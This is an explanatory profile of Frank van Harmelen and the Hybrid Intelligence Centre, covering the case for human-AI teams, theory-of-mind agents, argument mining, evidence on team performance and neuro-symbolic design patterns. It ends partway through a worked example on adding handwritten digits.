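# Frank van Harmelen and the Hybrid Intelligence Program

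## Van Harmelen, the Centre and the case against replacing people

Frank van Harmelen (born 1960) is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of knowledge representation and reasoning at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. He is best known for his part in the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data on the web in a form that programs can interpret. From 2020 to 2025 he led the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year Dutch research program on AI systems that work with people. Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence to reach goals that neither could reach alone, extending human abilities instead of replacing them. The program is based on the view that much of AI research chose the wrong goal in trying to build substitutes for people.

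### From rules to knowledge graphs

Van Harmelen studied mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam and took his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 1989. His thesis was on the efficiency of meta-level reasoning, in which a program reasons about its own reasoning, for instance about which rule to try next. In Edinburgh he also worked with the computer scientist Alan Bundy on planning mathematical proofs. He helped develop a logic toolkit there for expert systems, which are programs that support specialists by applying rules supplied by experts.

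All of this belongs to symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules to draw conclusions from them. Suppose a program stores the facts that Ana takes warfarin and that warfarin interacts with aspirin, along with a rule that a person who takes one drug should avoid any drug that interacts with it. The program can then derive a new fact, that Ana should avoid aspirin. The two original facts form a tiny knowledge graph, a network of named things (Ana, warfarin, aspirin) and labelled relations ("takes", "interacts with") that a computer can query and reason over. An ontology formally defines the classes and relations in a domain, which also lets a program infer new facts. If the ontology includes the rule that anyone who takes a drug is a patient, the program can infer that Ana is a patient.

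Programs can share ontologies only if they share a language for writing them. *Distinguished Service Award 2025*, a prize citation from the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), credits van Harmelen with co-designing and implementing OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which became the global standard. From 2008 to 2011 he was scientific director of LarKC, a project to build a platform for reasoning over very large bodies of Semantic Web data. In a September 2023 interview with Ammodo, *Frank van Harmelen on how humans and machines can work together successfully*, he said that expert systems of the 1980s ran on thousands of hand-written rules, while current systems have hundreds of millions.

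A neural network instead learns a function from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Given enough patient records, a network might learn to predict bleeding in people who take warfarin and aspirin together, but it would not contain the rule about interacting drugs as a line that a pharmacist could read or correct. Nobody would have to write the rule either, which matters for tasks like translation, van Harmelen's example in the interview, where no set of rules covers the whole job. Around 2018 his group turned to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines the two approaches.

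### The Hybrid Intelligence Centre

The Centre's money comes from Gravitation, a Dutch government program that funds research consortia for up to ten years. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) puts the grant at €19 million, University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) puts it at nearly €20 million, and van Harmelen usually rounds it to €20 million. A CV of the AI researcher Catholijn Jonker on the Dutch senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2021) lists a €19 million subsidy next to a second figure of €41.9 million, which is presumably the whole budget, including the universities' own contributions.

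Six universities started the program: the VU, the University of Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Later sources often count seven, probably because Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021 (University of Twente, *Hybrid Intelligence*).

Head counts for the programme vary with the date. In April 2020 van Harmelen expected "over 50" doctoral students and postdocs across the ten years, with some 30 staff. His slides from about mid-2025, *Hybrid Intelligence*, list 30 people hired in 2020–2023, 20 more in 2023–2026, and another 25 about to start. So 50 had been recruited by 2025, and the 75 in the EurAI citation matches the total including people not yet hired. The "around eighty" PhD students he mentioned to Ammodo in 2023 matches neither figure and was probably a loose projection.

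Their projects are fairly concrete. VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, from about early 2025, describes a surgical camera for microsurgeons in Rotterdam and a system that gives lifestyle advice to people with diabetes while keeping their doctors, nurses and pharmacists in the conversation. The Centre also founded a conference, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which first met in Amsterdam in 2022 and held its fifth edition in Brussels in July 2026. In *Characterising HHAI as a Research Field*, Kramer, Oey and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers from the conference's first four years and found a mix of disciplines and methods. Computer science still predominates, however, and the field is some way short of the even partnership with psychology, law and ethics that the program set out to build.

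Jonker, who was vice-coordinator in her 2021 CV, has since taken over. The news page of van Harmelen's group at VU Amsterdam reports that she joined the university in July 2025, one day a week, to lead the Centre. A conference program from that September also lists her as the Centre's coordinator (Jonker, 2025, *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations*).

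University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023) summarizes an interview with two members, Hayley Hung and Bart Verheij, that is the nearest thing to a public midterm review. The interview is a self-assessment from a time when the first doctoral students had nearly finished but had published little. Verheij described an experiment in which he and the doctoral student Cor Steging wrote down the Dutch rule that defines a tort (a wrong for which the law awards damages) as a symbolic model, used the model to generate example cases, and trained a machine-learning system on them. The system mostly gave the right answers but failed to recover the structure of the rule. Verheij concluded that for now people have to stay in the loop.

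### The argument for teams

*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, August 2020), the Centre's founding paper, defines hybrid intelligence in the terms given above and adds that hybrid intelligence systems must take ethical, legal and societal considerations into account. Van Harmelen is one of its 26 authors. The paper had 347 citations in Scopus, a citation index, by early 2026.

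Under this definition, a doctor and a diagnostic program have not achieved hybrid intelligence if they do no better together than the program does alone, because the program could have reached the goal without the doctor.

The 2020 agenda names four requirements for a machine partner and abbreviates them as CARE:

- Collaborative: it works in synergy with people.
- Adaptive: it learns from people and surroundings and adjusts to them.
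- Responsible: it behaves ethically and responsibly.
- Explainable: it and its human partners can share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies.

Van Harmelen made the case in his own name a few months earlier. *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* is a short essay that van Harmelen (2020) published on April 3 of that year. Neither text sets the argument out in steps, but read together they support this reconstruction:

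Premise 1: Human and machine intelligence differ in kind.

Premise 2: People have biases and limits that machines can offset.

Premise 3: Machines lack general knowledge of the world, a grasp of context and a sense of norms, which people have.

Conclusion: Teams of people and machines are a better goal for AI than machines that substitute for people.

Van Harmelen relies most on the first premise. In the essay, he writes that artificial intelligence may come to differ from human intelligence as much as an aeroplane's flight differs from a bird's, and that trying to swap one for the other means forcing a round peg into a square hole. In 2023 he told Ammodo that the idea that machine intelligence would eventually equal human intelligence was outdated.

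The comparison with flight supports less than he takes from it. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, yet they replaced pigeons for carrying mail, because senders cared about the letter arriving and not about how the carrier stayed up. One thing can replace another that works differently wherever both produce the same results. The comparison does show that copying people is a poor way to design a machine, and that a machine built on other principles will probably have different strengths; an aeroplane, for example, cannot land on a branch as a bird can. The case for teams also requires that human strengths continue to matter for the tasks in question, and whether they do depends on the task and the time.

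For the second premise, Akata and colleagues list poor handling of probabilities, short-termism, confirmation bias and in-group favoritism, among other faults, and connect them to societies' poor handling of problems such as pandemics and climate change. The psychology is well established. The claim that machines can offset these faults is weaker, because a second opinion helps only if it errs in different places from the first. Van Harmelen described computers to Ammodo as impartial, then warned in the same interview that models pick up human prejudice from their training data. Akata and colleagues are more careful in the agenda, where they write that people do not want machine biases in place of their own. A system trained on human writing will share some of its users' blind spots and will not correct those.

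The conclusion follows from the three premises only if a team can exploit the differences without losing the gain to misunderstanding, misplaced trust and delay. Experiments are needed to find out whether mixed teams outperform their stronger member.

### The forecasts he argues against

Van Harmelen's standard evidence against replacement is a set of failed predictions, which he has shown in talks since at least 2020. Elon Musk guessed in 2015 that full autonomy in cars was about three years away. In a June 2022 talk, reported in Amsterdam Economic Board's *Why don’t humans and machines get along?*, van Harmelen said that Musk had been predicting self-driving cars within three years for ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in late 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better within five years. The machine-learning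 researcher Andrew Ng said in 2016 that a radiologist might be in greater danger of being replaced than their executive assistant.

The first two forecasts failed on their own terms. Hinton's five years ran out in 2021 and Musk's three in 2018, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. But radiology and driving have since developed differently. In October 2020, six months after van Harmelen's essay, the Alphabet company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix, and it later expanded to other American cities. Waymo's cars are far from being able to drive everywhere, but they do the driver's job while the passenger sits in the back seat, as the press forecasts in his essay had promised for 2020. The forecasters were wrong about how soon self-driving cars would arrive and how widely they could operate, but their failure is now much weaker evidence that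 driving cannot be handed over to machines.

Radiology suits his argument better, because Hinton's remark joins a prediction (software will read images better) to a recommendation (stop training radiologists), and the second follows from the first only if reading images is all a radiologist does. Van Harmelen can therefore reject the recommendation without denying the prediction. In the Ammodo interview, he said that radiologists would "not soon" give way to computers and would work with systems that suggest diagnoses. This is also a forecast, and events could prove it wrong, as they could the ones he criticizes. He seems aware of this, since he added that he had stopped making predictions after ChatGPT surprised him at the end of 2022.

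### How narrow are the machines?

Premise 3 has changed most since 2020. The agenda called AI systems "idiots savants" that match or beat experts only within a very narrow range. It therefore warned that users will overestimate this range and deploy systems where they are incompetent, and that human experts must stay in the loop to prevent this.

The phrase no longer describes current systems, which can complete tasks that are not narrow in the sense the agenda meant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks, public models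 now reach up to 27 hours, or about three days of an engineer's work.

Two things in the METR results still favor the agenda. First, the time horizon is defined at a 50% success rate, so someone or something must still find out which half of the attempts succeeded. This is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when it cannot. Second, the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people when scoring philosophical arguments. The remaining gap is roughly where van Harmelen would expect it, but it is a difference of degree, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks as well.

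The line Van Harmelen drew between what AI can and cannot do in science has moved quickly. Around early 2025 he told VU Amsterdam that AI could review literature and analyze data but could not yet formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments, though it might in future. That October a doctoral student in his group defended a thesis on predicting new hypotheses from existing scientific work. By mid-2026 Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) described a coming wave of AI-generated hypotheses and experiments, with validation as the main difficulty, and Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) described a team of software agents that propose and refine hypotheses, with uses in antimicrobial resistance and liver fibrosis.

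AI companies are a harder test, since few workplaces have better tools or more reason to automate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

This figure seems to favor hybrid intelligence, but "steer or contribute" can cover anything from a one-line instruction to writing half the code. The figure also doesn't show whether the division of labor is stable or a stage on the way to full automation, and other evidence from the same autumn suggests that it is shifting. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster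 Gemini releases* (2026) reported. METR estimated that capabilities at the rival company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

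### Cannot and should not

Van Harmelen tends to combine two claims, that people should not build machines to replace humans and that machines cannot replace them. A single sentence of the 2020 essay makes the normative claim by calling replacement "socially unattractive" and the empirical one by adding that it "makes little scientific sense."

The empirical claim no longer holds in general as AI gets stronger. It was always several claims about separate tasks. Some have failed, such as the one about driving a taxi in Phoenix, and others hold for now, such as the one about judging whether a research idea is any good, so anyone defending the claim in 2026 has to specify the task and the year.

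The normative claim still holds, because it never depended on machines being weak. Akata and colleagues write that "we do not want to be ruled by machines and their decisions", and a machine that made good decisions would still be ruling us. Van Harmelen's later remarks tend towards the same view. He told VU Amsterdam that he did not know what the future of human-AI collaboration would look like, and hoped norms, values, responsibility and cooperation would stay central to it.

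But the claim has become harder to defend. In 2020 nobody had to choose between the two claims, because the team was the more humane arrangement and supposedly also performed better. If a program one day reads scans more accurately alone than with a radiologist, keeping the radiologist in the decision will lead to more wrong diagnoses. A defender then has to say what justifies those errors, whether it is control over decisions, the survival of a skill or people's livelihoods. Neither the essay nor the agenda argues this at any length. The answer will also differ from job to job, since the reasons for wanting a human judge in a criminal court hardly apply to a human translator of washing-machine manuals.

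## What a machine needs to work in a team with people

Whether a mixed team outperforms its stronger member depends partly on how good a partner the machine is. The first two CARE requirements, collaboration and adaptation, describe what a good partner can do. Akata and colleagues require much more than the usual arrangement, in which a person checks a program's output.

### Beyond checking outputs

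In human-in-the-loop machine learning, a program produces outputs and a person corrects or approves them. If the program never learns about the person, only the person adapts. A radiologist who checks a program's readings learns over time which scans it gets wrong, but the program flags scans the same way whether she is fresh or at the end of a night shift. Akata and colleagues want the adaptation to be reciprocal, so the program would also need to track her strengths and weaknesses and offer help before she asks.

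The two would also need a shared plan. Computer scientists have long known how to divide a job among several software agents and monitor its progress, but Akata and colleagues warn that these methods may fail once people join. People react differently from programs when something unexpected happens, and they don't always take orders from a machine. As an example of a better approach, Akata and colleagues cite a robotics team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which designed its system around what operator and robot needed from each other and came second in a DARPA contest. They treat this as proof that the method works, but a single contest result is weak evidence for that.

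Both abilities depend on theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends.

### Theory of mind in a simple game

Suppose Mia and Tom play rock-paper-scissors many times in a row, and both have mostly played paper so far. Mia's next move depends on how far she reasons about Tom:

- Zero-order: Mia looks only at Tom's past moves. She expects paper again and plays scissors.
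- First-order: Mia puts herself in Tom's place. He has seen her play paper, so he will expect paper and play scissors. She plays rock.
- Second-order: Mia considers that Tom may be putting himself in her place. He would then expect her to answer his usual paper with scissors, and he would play rock. She plays paper.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, built software agents that reason in this way. Each agent stores its expectations as probabilities. If it gives its opponent a 50% chance of playing rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, then paper has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, against −0.1 for rock and −0.2 for scissors, so it plays paper. After each game it shifts its probabilities towards the opponent's last move by an amount called the learning speed. At a learning speed of 0.6, a 10% expectation of scissors rises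 to 64% after the opponent plays scissors once (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6). Agents capable of higher orders make a separate prediction at each order and weight each prediction by their confidence in it.

The agents then played each other in 500 trials of 20 games for every combination of learning speeds. First-order agents beat zero-order ones on average if their learning speed was above 0.1, and won almost every round when both sides learned fast. Second-order agents beat first-order ones by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and fourth-order agents had none over third-order ones, so the faster learner usually won.

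Rock-paper-scissors could explain part of this decline, because three moves allow only three different predictions. In the example above, third-order reasoning would bring Mia back to scissors, where she started. De Weerd and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a five-move version and a bidding game that takes several rounds, but third-order reasoning added little in either.

These simulations are contests between programs in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so they are only indirect evidence about teams. Trading is closer to teamwork because both sides can benefit from a deal. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, found the same pattern in trading. First-order agents made better trades, second-order agents did better still by taking competing offers into account, and higher orders brought smaller gains. The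 group has since studied a game in which players can also signal to each other, which allows both cooperation and deception (Top, de Weerd and colleagues, 2025, *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*).

According to VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025), van Harmelen summarizes this research by saying that computers with a theory of mind do better than those without one in both competitive and collaborative settings. The simulations support this claim up to second-order theory of mind. Akata and colleagues cite earlier work in which such agents helped people negotiate better outcomes, but modeling people is harder than modeling programs because a real colleague has thousands of beliefs and goals, and a program cannot follow them all. In *TOMA*, Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues propose grouping these beliefs and goals into broader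 abstractions and reasoning about those instead.

Language models have acquired some of this ability without anyone programming the orders in. A January 2026 article is titled *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. But a team member also has to act on what it infers about other people's beliefs, and answering questions does not test that. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a ten-round game that does. One player knows which of two boxes contains a reward and must either help a second player find it or lead them away from it. The players exchange messages in every third round.

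### Learning after deployment

Akata and colleagues argue that a machine partner's skills cannot be fixed before deployment, because teams, tasks, relationships and preferences all change. For example, a program that gives lifestyle advice to someone with diabetes has to adapt when the patient starts working nights, a new nurse takes over or the doctor changes the medication. If the program stopped learning at release, its advice would soon be out of date.

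But continued learning conflicts with safety. If a hospital tests the program in March and the program has changed by June, the hospital no longer knows how safe it is. Learning also makes decisions harder to trace. To find out why the program recommended a long walk on June 3, an investigator needs the data, settings and concepts it was using on that date, so Akata and colleagues want the system to record every change to them.

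They name three ways to constrain what a system learns. Applied to the diabetes program, they might look like this:

- The reward or loss function, which is the score that the system learns to raise or lower. Engineers could subtract points whenever advice leads to dangerously low blood sugar.
- Symbolic rules. The program could contain an explicit rule that it never changes an insulin dose without a doctor's approval.
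- Limits on exploration. A learning system has to try new things to find out whether they work, and engineers could restrict it to small variations on advice that the care team already accepts.

Each of these has a weakness. A penalty discourages bad advice but does not forbid it, so the system may still give such advice if the expected gain is large enough. A rule forbids it, but only in cases that somebody thought to write down. Limits on exploration also keep the system from discovering better advice than it currently gives. The agenda doesn't say how to choose among them, and a medical system would probably need all three.

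Large neural networks can also lose what they learned before when engineers train them on new material, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, note that, surprisingly, it seems to be worse in larger language models. One of their suggestions is to write a domain's rules down as an ontology and raise an alarm when new data or the system's own outputs violate them. People would then find out sooner that the system was drifting, though the alarm would not stop the drift.

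### What the Centre has built and measured

The Centre's most informative experiment is about argument mining, the extraction of arguments from text. In spring 2020 more than 26,000 Dutch citizens commented on options for relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. The researchers who advised the government had one month, and they managed to analyze less than 8% of the written feedback. Van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, later used comments on three of the options to test a method called HyEnA, which divides the work between people and software in three phases:

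1. An algorithm picks opinions that differ as much as possible from those a person has already read. Five people per option read 51 opinions each and write down the arguments they find.
2. A new group judges whether pairs of arguments make the same point. The software infers the answer for about 60% of the pairs, then groups similar arguments together.
3. ChatGPT writes one sentence to represent each group.

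The automated baseline was ArgKP, a 2020 system that picks representative comments and matches the other comments to them. On the same varied set, HyEnA matched 34% of the opinions to one of its arguments, and ArgKP matched 16%. Human judges accepted 80% of HyEnA's matches and 56% of ArgKP's.

Van der Meer and colleagues also compared HyEnA with six experts, who had read an estimated 3,000 opinions to HyEnA's 765. Across the three options, HyEnA found 25 of the experts' 30 arguments and 10 others. For example, it missed an argument about building herd immunity and added one about young people's physical well-being.

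The comparison of 765 opinions with 3,000 understates the work HyEnA required. Its crowd workers also judged about 3,300 pairs of arguments, several people to a pair, and they often disagreed. The experiment also didn't test a language model doing the whole job alone, which is now the most important competitor. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might beat ArgKP, but they worry that it would invent arguments or drop minority views. Those are good reasons to test one, and models have improved greatly since. The result shows only that people and software together beat an automated system from 2020.

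HyEnA is also limited as a teammate, because the software has no model of the people it works with and they cannot renegotiate the plan. It succeeds because its designers decided in advance which steps need human judgment. Some annotators also reported more sympathy for the people whose comments they had read, a benefit that the scores don't measure. That sympathy may be valuable in public consultation even if a program could write the same list on its own.

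The diabetes system and the surgical camera are closer to van Harmelen's idea of a team. According to VU Amsterdam, the diabetes system is meant to make the staff's advice clearer to patients without adding to the staff's workload, and the camera is meant to understand medical language. The university reports no measurements for either. A test of the diabetes system would have to measure the staff's working hours as well as the patients' health.

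### Why a partner's mistakes are hard to predict

To decide when to trust a colleague, people need some idea of where the colleague is likely to go wrong. Ilievski and colleagues explain why this is difficult with machines. Their paper is about generalization, the transfer of knowledge from particular examples to new situations. Van Harmelen co-led the paper, which grew out of a 2024 seminar and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025.

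People form concepts from a few examples, combine them freely and draw on common sense about causes. Statistical systems such as neural networks instead extract patterns from large amounts of data. They are accurate on cases that resemble the data, but may rely on features a person would consider irrelevant. Ilievski and colleagues mention an image classifier that tells oranges from avocados by color alone. It could score perfectly in testing and then mistake an unripe green orange for an avocado. A person who had watched it sort a thousand fruits correctly would not expect this mistake, because she would easily recognize a green orange as an orange.

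Both sides also overgeneralize, language models by making up facts and people by stereotyping. This is a more precise version of the argument from complementary strengths, and it has a drawback that van Harmelen's short essay left out. The differences that let partners correct each other also make it harder for each to know when the other needs correcting.

Ilievski and colleagues think that for most purposes it is enough if the human and the machine reach compatible answers, however they got there. But when their answers conflict, as when a program diagnoses tumor type 1 and the doctor diagnoses type 3, comparing the answers won't settle the matter. The two then need a common set of concepts in which to compare their reasons.

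Parts of the comparison are already dated. A table in the paper lists statistical methods as unable to learn from a few samples, but the text describes language models as remarkably good at this. The advice to look for unexpected failures still holds, because a system can generalize very well and yet fail where no person would.

### Do teams beat their better member?

Ilievski and colleagues concede that in many domains human-AI teams still do worse than the best model or the best person alone. The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports its results in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical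 spread of scores. A negative value means the team did worse.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
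| Same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the team's stronger member would have done better alone. Teams look more promising on creation tasks, such as writing a text, than on choosing from a fixed set of options, although with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance.

The last two rows are the most important for van Harmelen. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with a study that used the same design for several tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. If that is right, teams will lose their advantage as AI improves, because it will outperform people at more tasks,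 as it did with the hotel reviews.

Defenders of hybrid intelligence can reply that these were hardly teams in the agenda's sense. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, the arrangement Akata and colleagues wanted to go beyond. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether dividing the work this way helps. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, and Akata and colleagues define hybrid intelligence by goals of that kind.

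The reply is fair, so the meta-analysis does not refute the program, but it doesn't support it either. Someone still has to build machine partners with a theory of mind and a shared plan, and show that they close the gap.

One result suggests that these abilities may not be necessary. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different errors. This is good evidence for van Harmelen's claim about complementary strengths, but a formula combined the diagnoses, so no person or machine had to model another's mind.

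It is uncertain how long such gains will last. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) doubt that complementary strengths can secure a role for people in the long run, since AI may come to match or bypass whatever people now add. They think other reasons to involve people will last. People may value taking part, or need to answer for the outcome. And in some tasks the goal takes shape along the way, as when a client discovers what kind of house she wants by rejecting three designs. This last reason supports a narrower role for people than the agenda had in mind, though, because the client is needed to judge the designs, but the architect could be a machine.

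### The scientific assistant

Research is a good test of these requirements because van Harmelen has said which steps he thought AI could take. He told VU Amsterdam that science is a cycle: review the literature, form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, analyze the results and publish. In early 2025, he thought forming hypotheses and designing experiments were the two steps AI still couldn't do.

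His claim about hypotheses was out of date almost as soon as he made it. In the same interview he mentioned a Google program that works with scientists, presumably the "AI co-scientist" announced in February 2025, which Google built to generate hypotheses. In May 2025 Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, described Robin, a system that could also design experiments. Robin proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. It then designed a follow-up experiment to find out how the drug works. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analyzed the data.

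As programs get better at proposing hypotheses, testing them is likely to become the bottleneck. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, an assistant that only produces more will lengthen the backlog. It would be more useful if it helped the group choose which ideas to test. That choice depends on the group's equipment, what its members already believe and which result would change their minds. To know those things, an assistant would need a model of its partners, which was a goal of the 2020 agenda.

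## How learning and symbolic reasoning are combined

An assistant that models its partners has to learn from what they say and do, and its partners need to be able to check and correct its conclusions about them. Neural networks are good at this kind of learning, while symbolic systems make correction easier. Much of van Harmelen's technical work since about 2018 is about combining the two in one system.

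### Complementary weaknesses

Van Harmelen, in *Symbolic & Sub-Symbolic AI*, a set of lecture slides, gives the "working hypothesis" of neuro-symbolic AI: knowledge-driven and data-driven systems have complementary strengths and weaknesses, so AI needs combinations of both. His comparison runs roughly like this:

| | Symbolic systems | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Experts write the knowledge by hand | Training takes a lot of data |
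| Scale | Too many facts cause a combinatorial explosion | Too few examples give poor results |
| Explanation | People can follow the steps | The network is a black box |
| Unfamiliar cases | Performance falls off a cliff | Errors rise on data unlike the training data |

Combinatorial explosion happens easily. A reasoner that has to consider every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million cases to consider, and with 40 facts it has about a trillion.

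The last row of the table shows that both kinds of system do badly on unfamiliar cases, so combining them helps there only if they fail on different ones. A combined system can also require people both to collect data and to write rules, although language models have reduced the work of writing rules. *Modular Design Patterns for Generative Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (De Boer, Smit and colleagues, 2024) describes KnowGL, a program that uses a language model to extract knowledge graphs from documents.

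### The boxology

By 2019, researchers from several fields had combined learning and symbolic reasoning in so many ways, and described their systems in such different terms, that the work was hard to survey. In *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019) proposed a diagram notation for comparing these systems. Ovals stand for processes, which either learn (go from examples to something general) or reason (go from general statements to particular conclusions). Boxes stand for inputs and outputs, which are either data, such as pixels, or symbols. The diagrams show how the parts fit together, but not which algorithm each process uses.

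One common pattern is a straight line:

data → learner → symbols → reasoner → symbols

Van Harmelen and ten Teije use it for systems that explain their own outputs. A network labels a picture, and a reasoner then constructs a justification for the label. But van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, who extended the notation in 2021, warn that the justification may not reflect what happened inside the network. If a network labels a hat as a crown because it is yellow, a reasoner can still produce a plausible justification from the fact that queens wear crowns.

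AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, has the same diagram. Van Harmelen and ten Teije write that it combines learned functions that evaluate board positions with a classical tree search that uses them to choose a move, contrary to the popular belief that it is a single machine-learning system. They are right about the architecture, but the search reasons only in a limited sense, because it applies the rules of Go to possible moves and contains no strategic knowledge that a player could read. The diagram's straight line also doesn't show that the search uses the learned functions many times before each move. De Boer and colleagues note that the notation still had no way to show repetition in 2024.

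In another pattern, symbolic knowledge goes into the learner alongside the data. One way is to use a semantic loss, a penalty during training for breaking a rule. Suppose the rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. If the network gives 90% of its probability to combinations that obey the rule, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gives them only 10%, the penalty is about 2.3, and training pushes the network harder towards obeying the rule. When van Harmelen and ten Teije diagrammed this method, they got the same diagram as for Logic Tensor Networks, a technique that looks quite different on paper. They concluded that both do essentially the same thing, which the original papers had not mentioned. This is the best evidence that the notation is useful, because it revealed a similarity they hadn't built into it.

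A reasoner can also control a learner. It keeps a symbolic description of how the training is going and decides what the learner should train on next, which settings to use and when to stop. Van Harmelen and ten Teije compare this to a student who reflects on her own progress. Van Harmelen's 1989 thesis dealt with a similar setup, but the system being controlled was another reasoner instead of a neural network.

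Van Harmelen and ten Teije checked their patterns against more than 50 papers from the previous decade and report that every system fitted one of them. This is weaker support than it seems, because they chose the papers themselves and their notation, which has two kinds of oval and two kinds of box, is abstract enough to fit almost anything.

In *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021), van Bekkum, de Boer, van Harmelen and colleagues expanded the set to more than 15 patterns. They added a hexagon for models, so that a diagram can distinguish training a network from using it, and a triangle for human or software actors. They tried the notation on two practical projects, one matching job seekers to vacancies and one helping a robot choose its next action. The job-matching team had been using a large drawing of boxes and arrows that did not clearly separate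 processes from data, and the new diagram was easier to read. In *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems* (2025), Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen applied the notation to 68 medical systems. They drew precise diagrams of five architectures that other researchers had described informally, and found the same elementary patterns throughout.

The medical analysis shows that the notation can describe systems its inventors did not have in mind. None of these checks shows whether one pattern works better than another, which an engineer choosing between them would want to know.

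Van Harmelen and ten Teije admit that they could not find a crisp way to make the basic distinction between data and symbols. Van Bekkum and colleagues propose that a symbol must stand for something in the world, combine with other symbols by formal rules, and allow operations that produce new symbols. A photo of Ana is then data, and her name in a knowledge graph is a symbol. But they still call the distinction contentious, and they class text as data, although the words "Ana takes warfarin" also stand for things and combine by rules. This was a minor philosophical problem in 2019, but it matters more now that the most important AI systems take in and produce text.

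### Adding two handwritten digits

Van Harmelen's slides use a toy task, adding two handwritten digits, to illustrate the benefits of combining learning with symbolic reasoning. Each image has 784 pixels. A single network can take both images and choose one of 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, without identifying either digit. In the modular version, a network identifies the digit in each image separately, and a symbolic rule adds the two digits.

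Suppose the network is unsure about both images:

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 |

The probability of a sum is the total over all pairs of digits that produce it:

P(sum = 8) = Σ P₁(a) × P₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = 8

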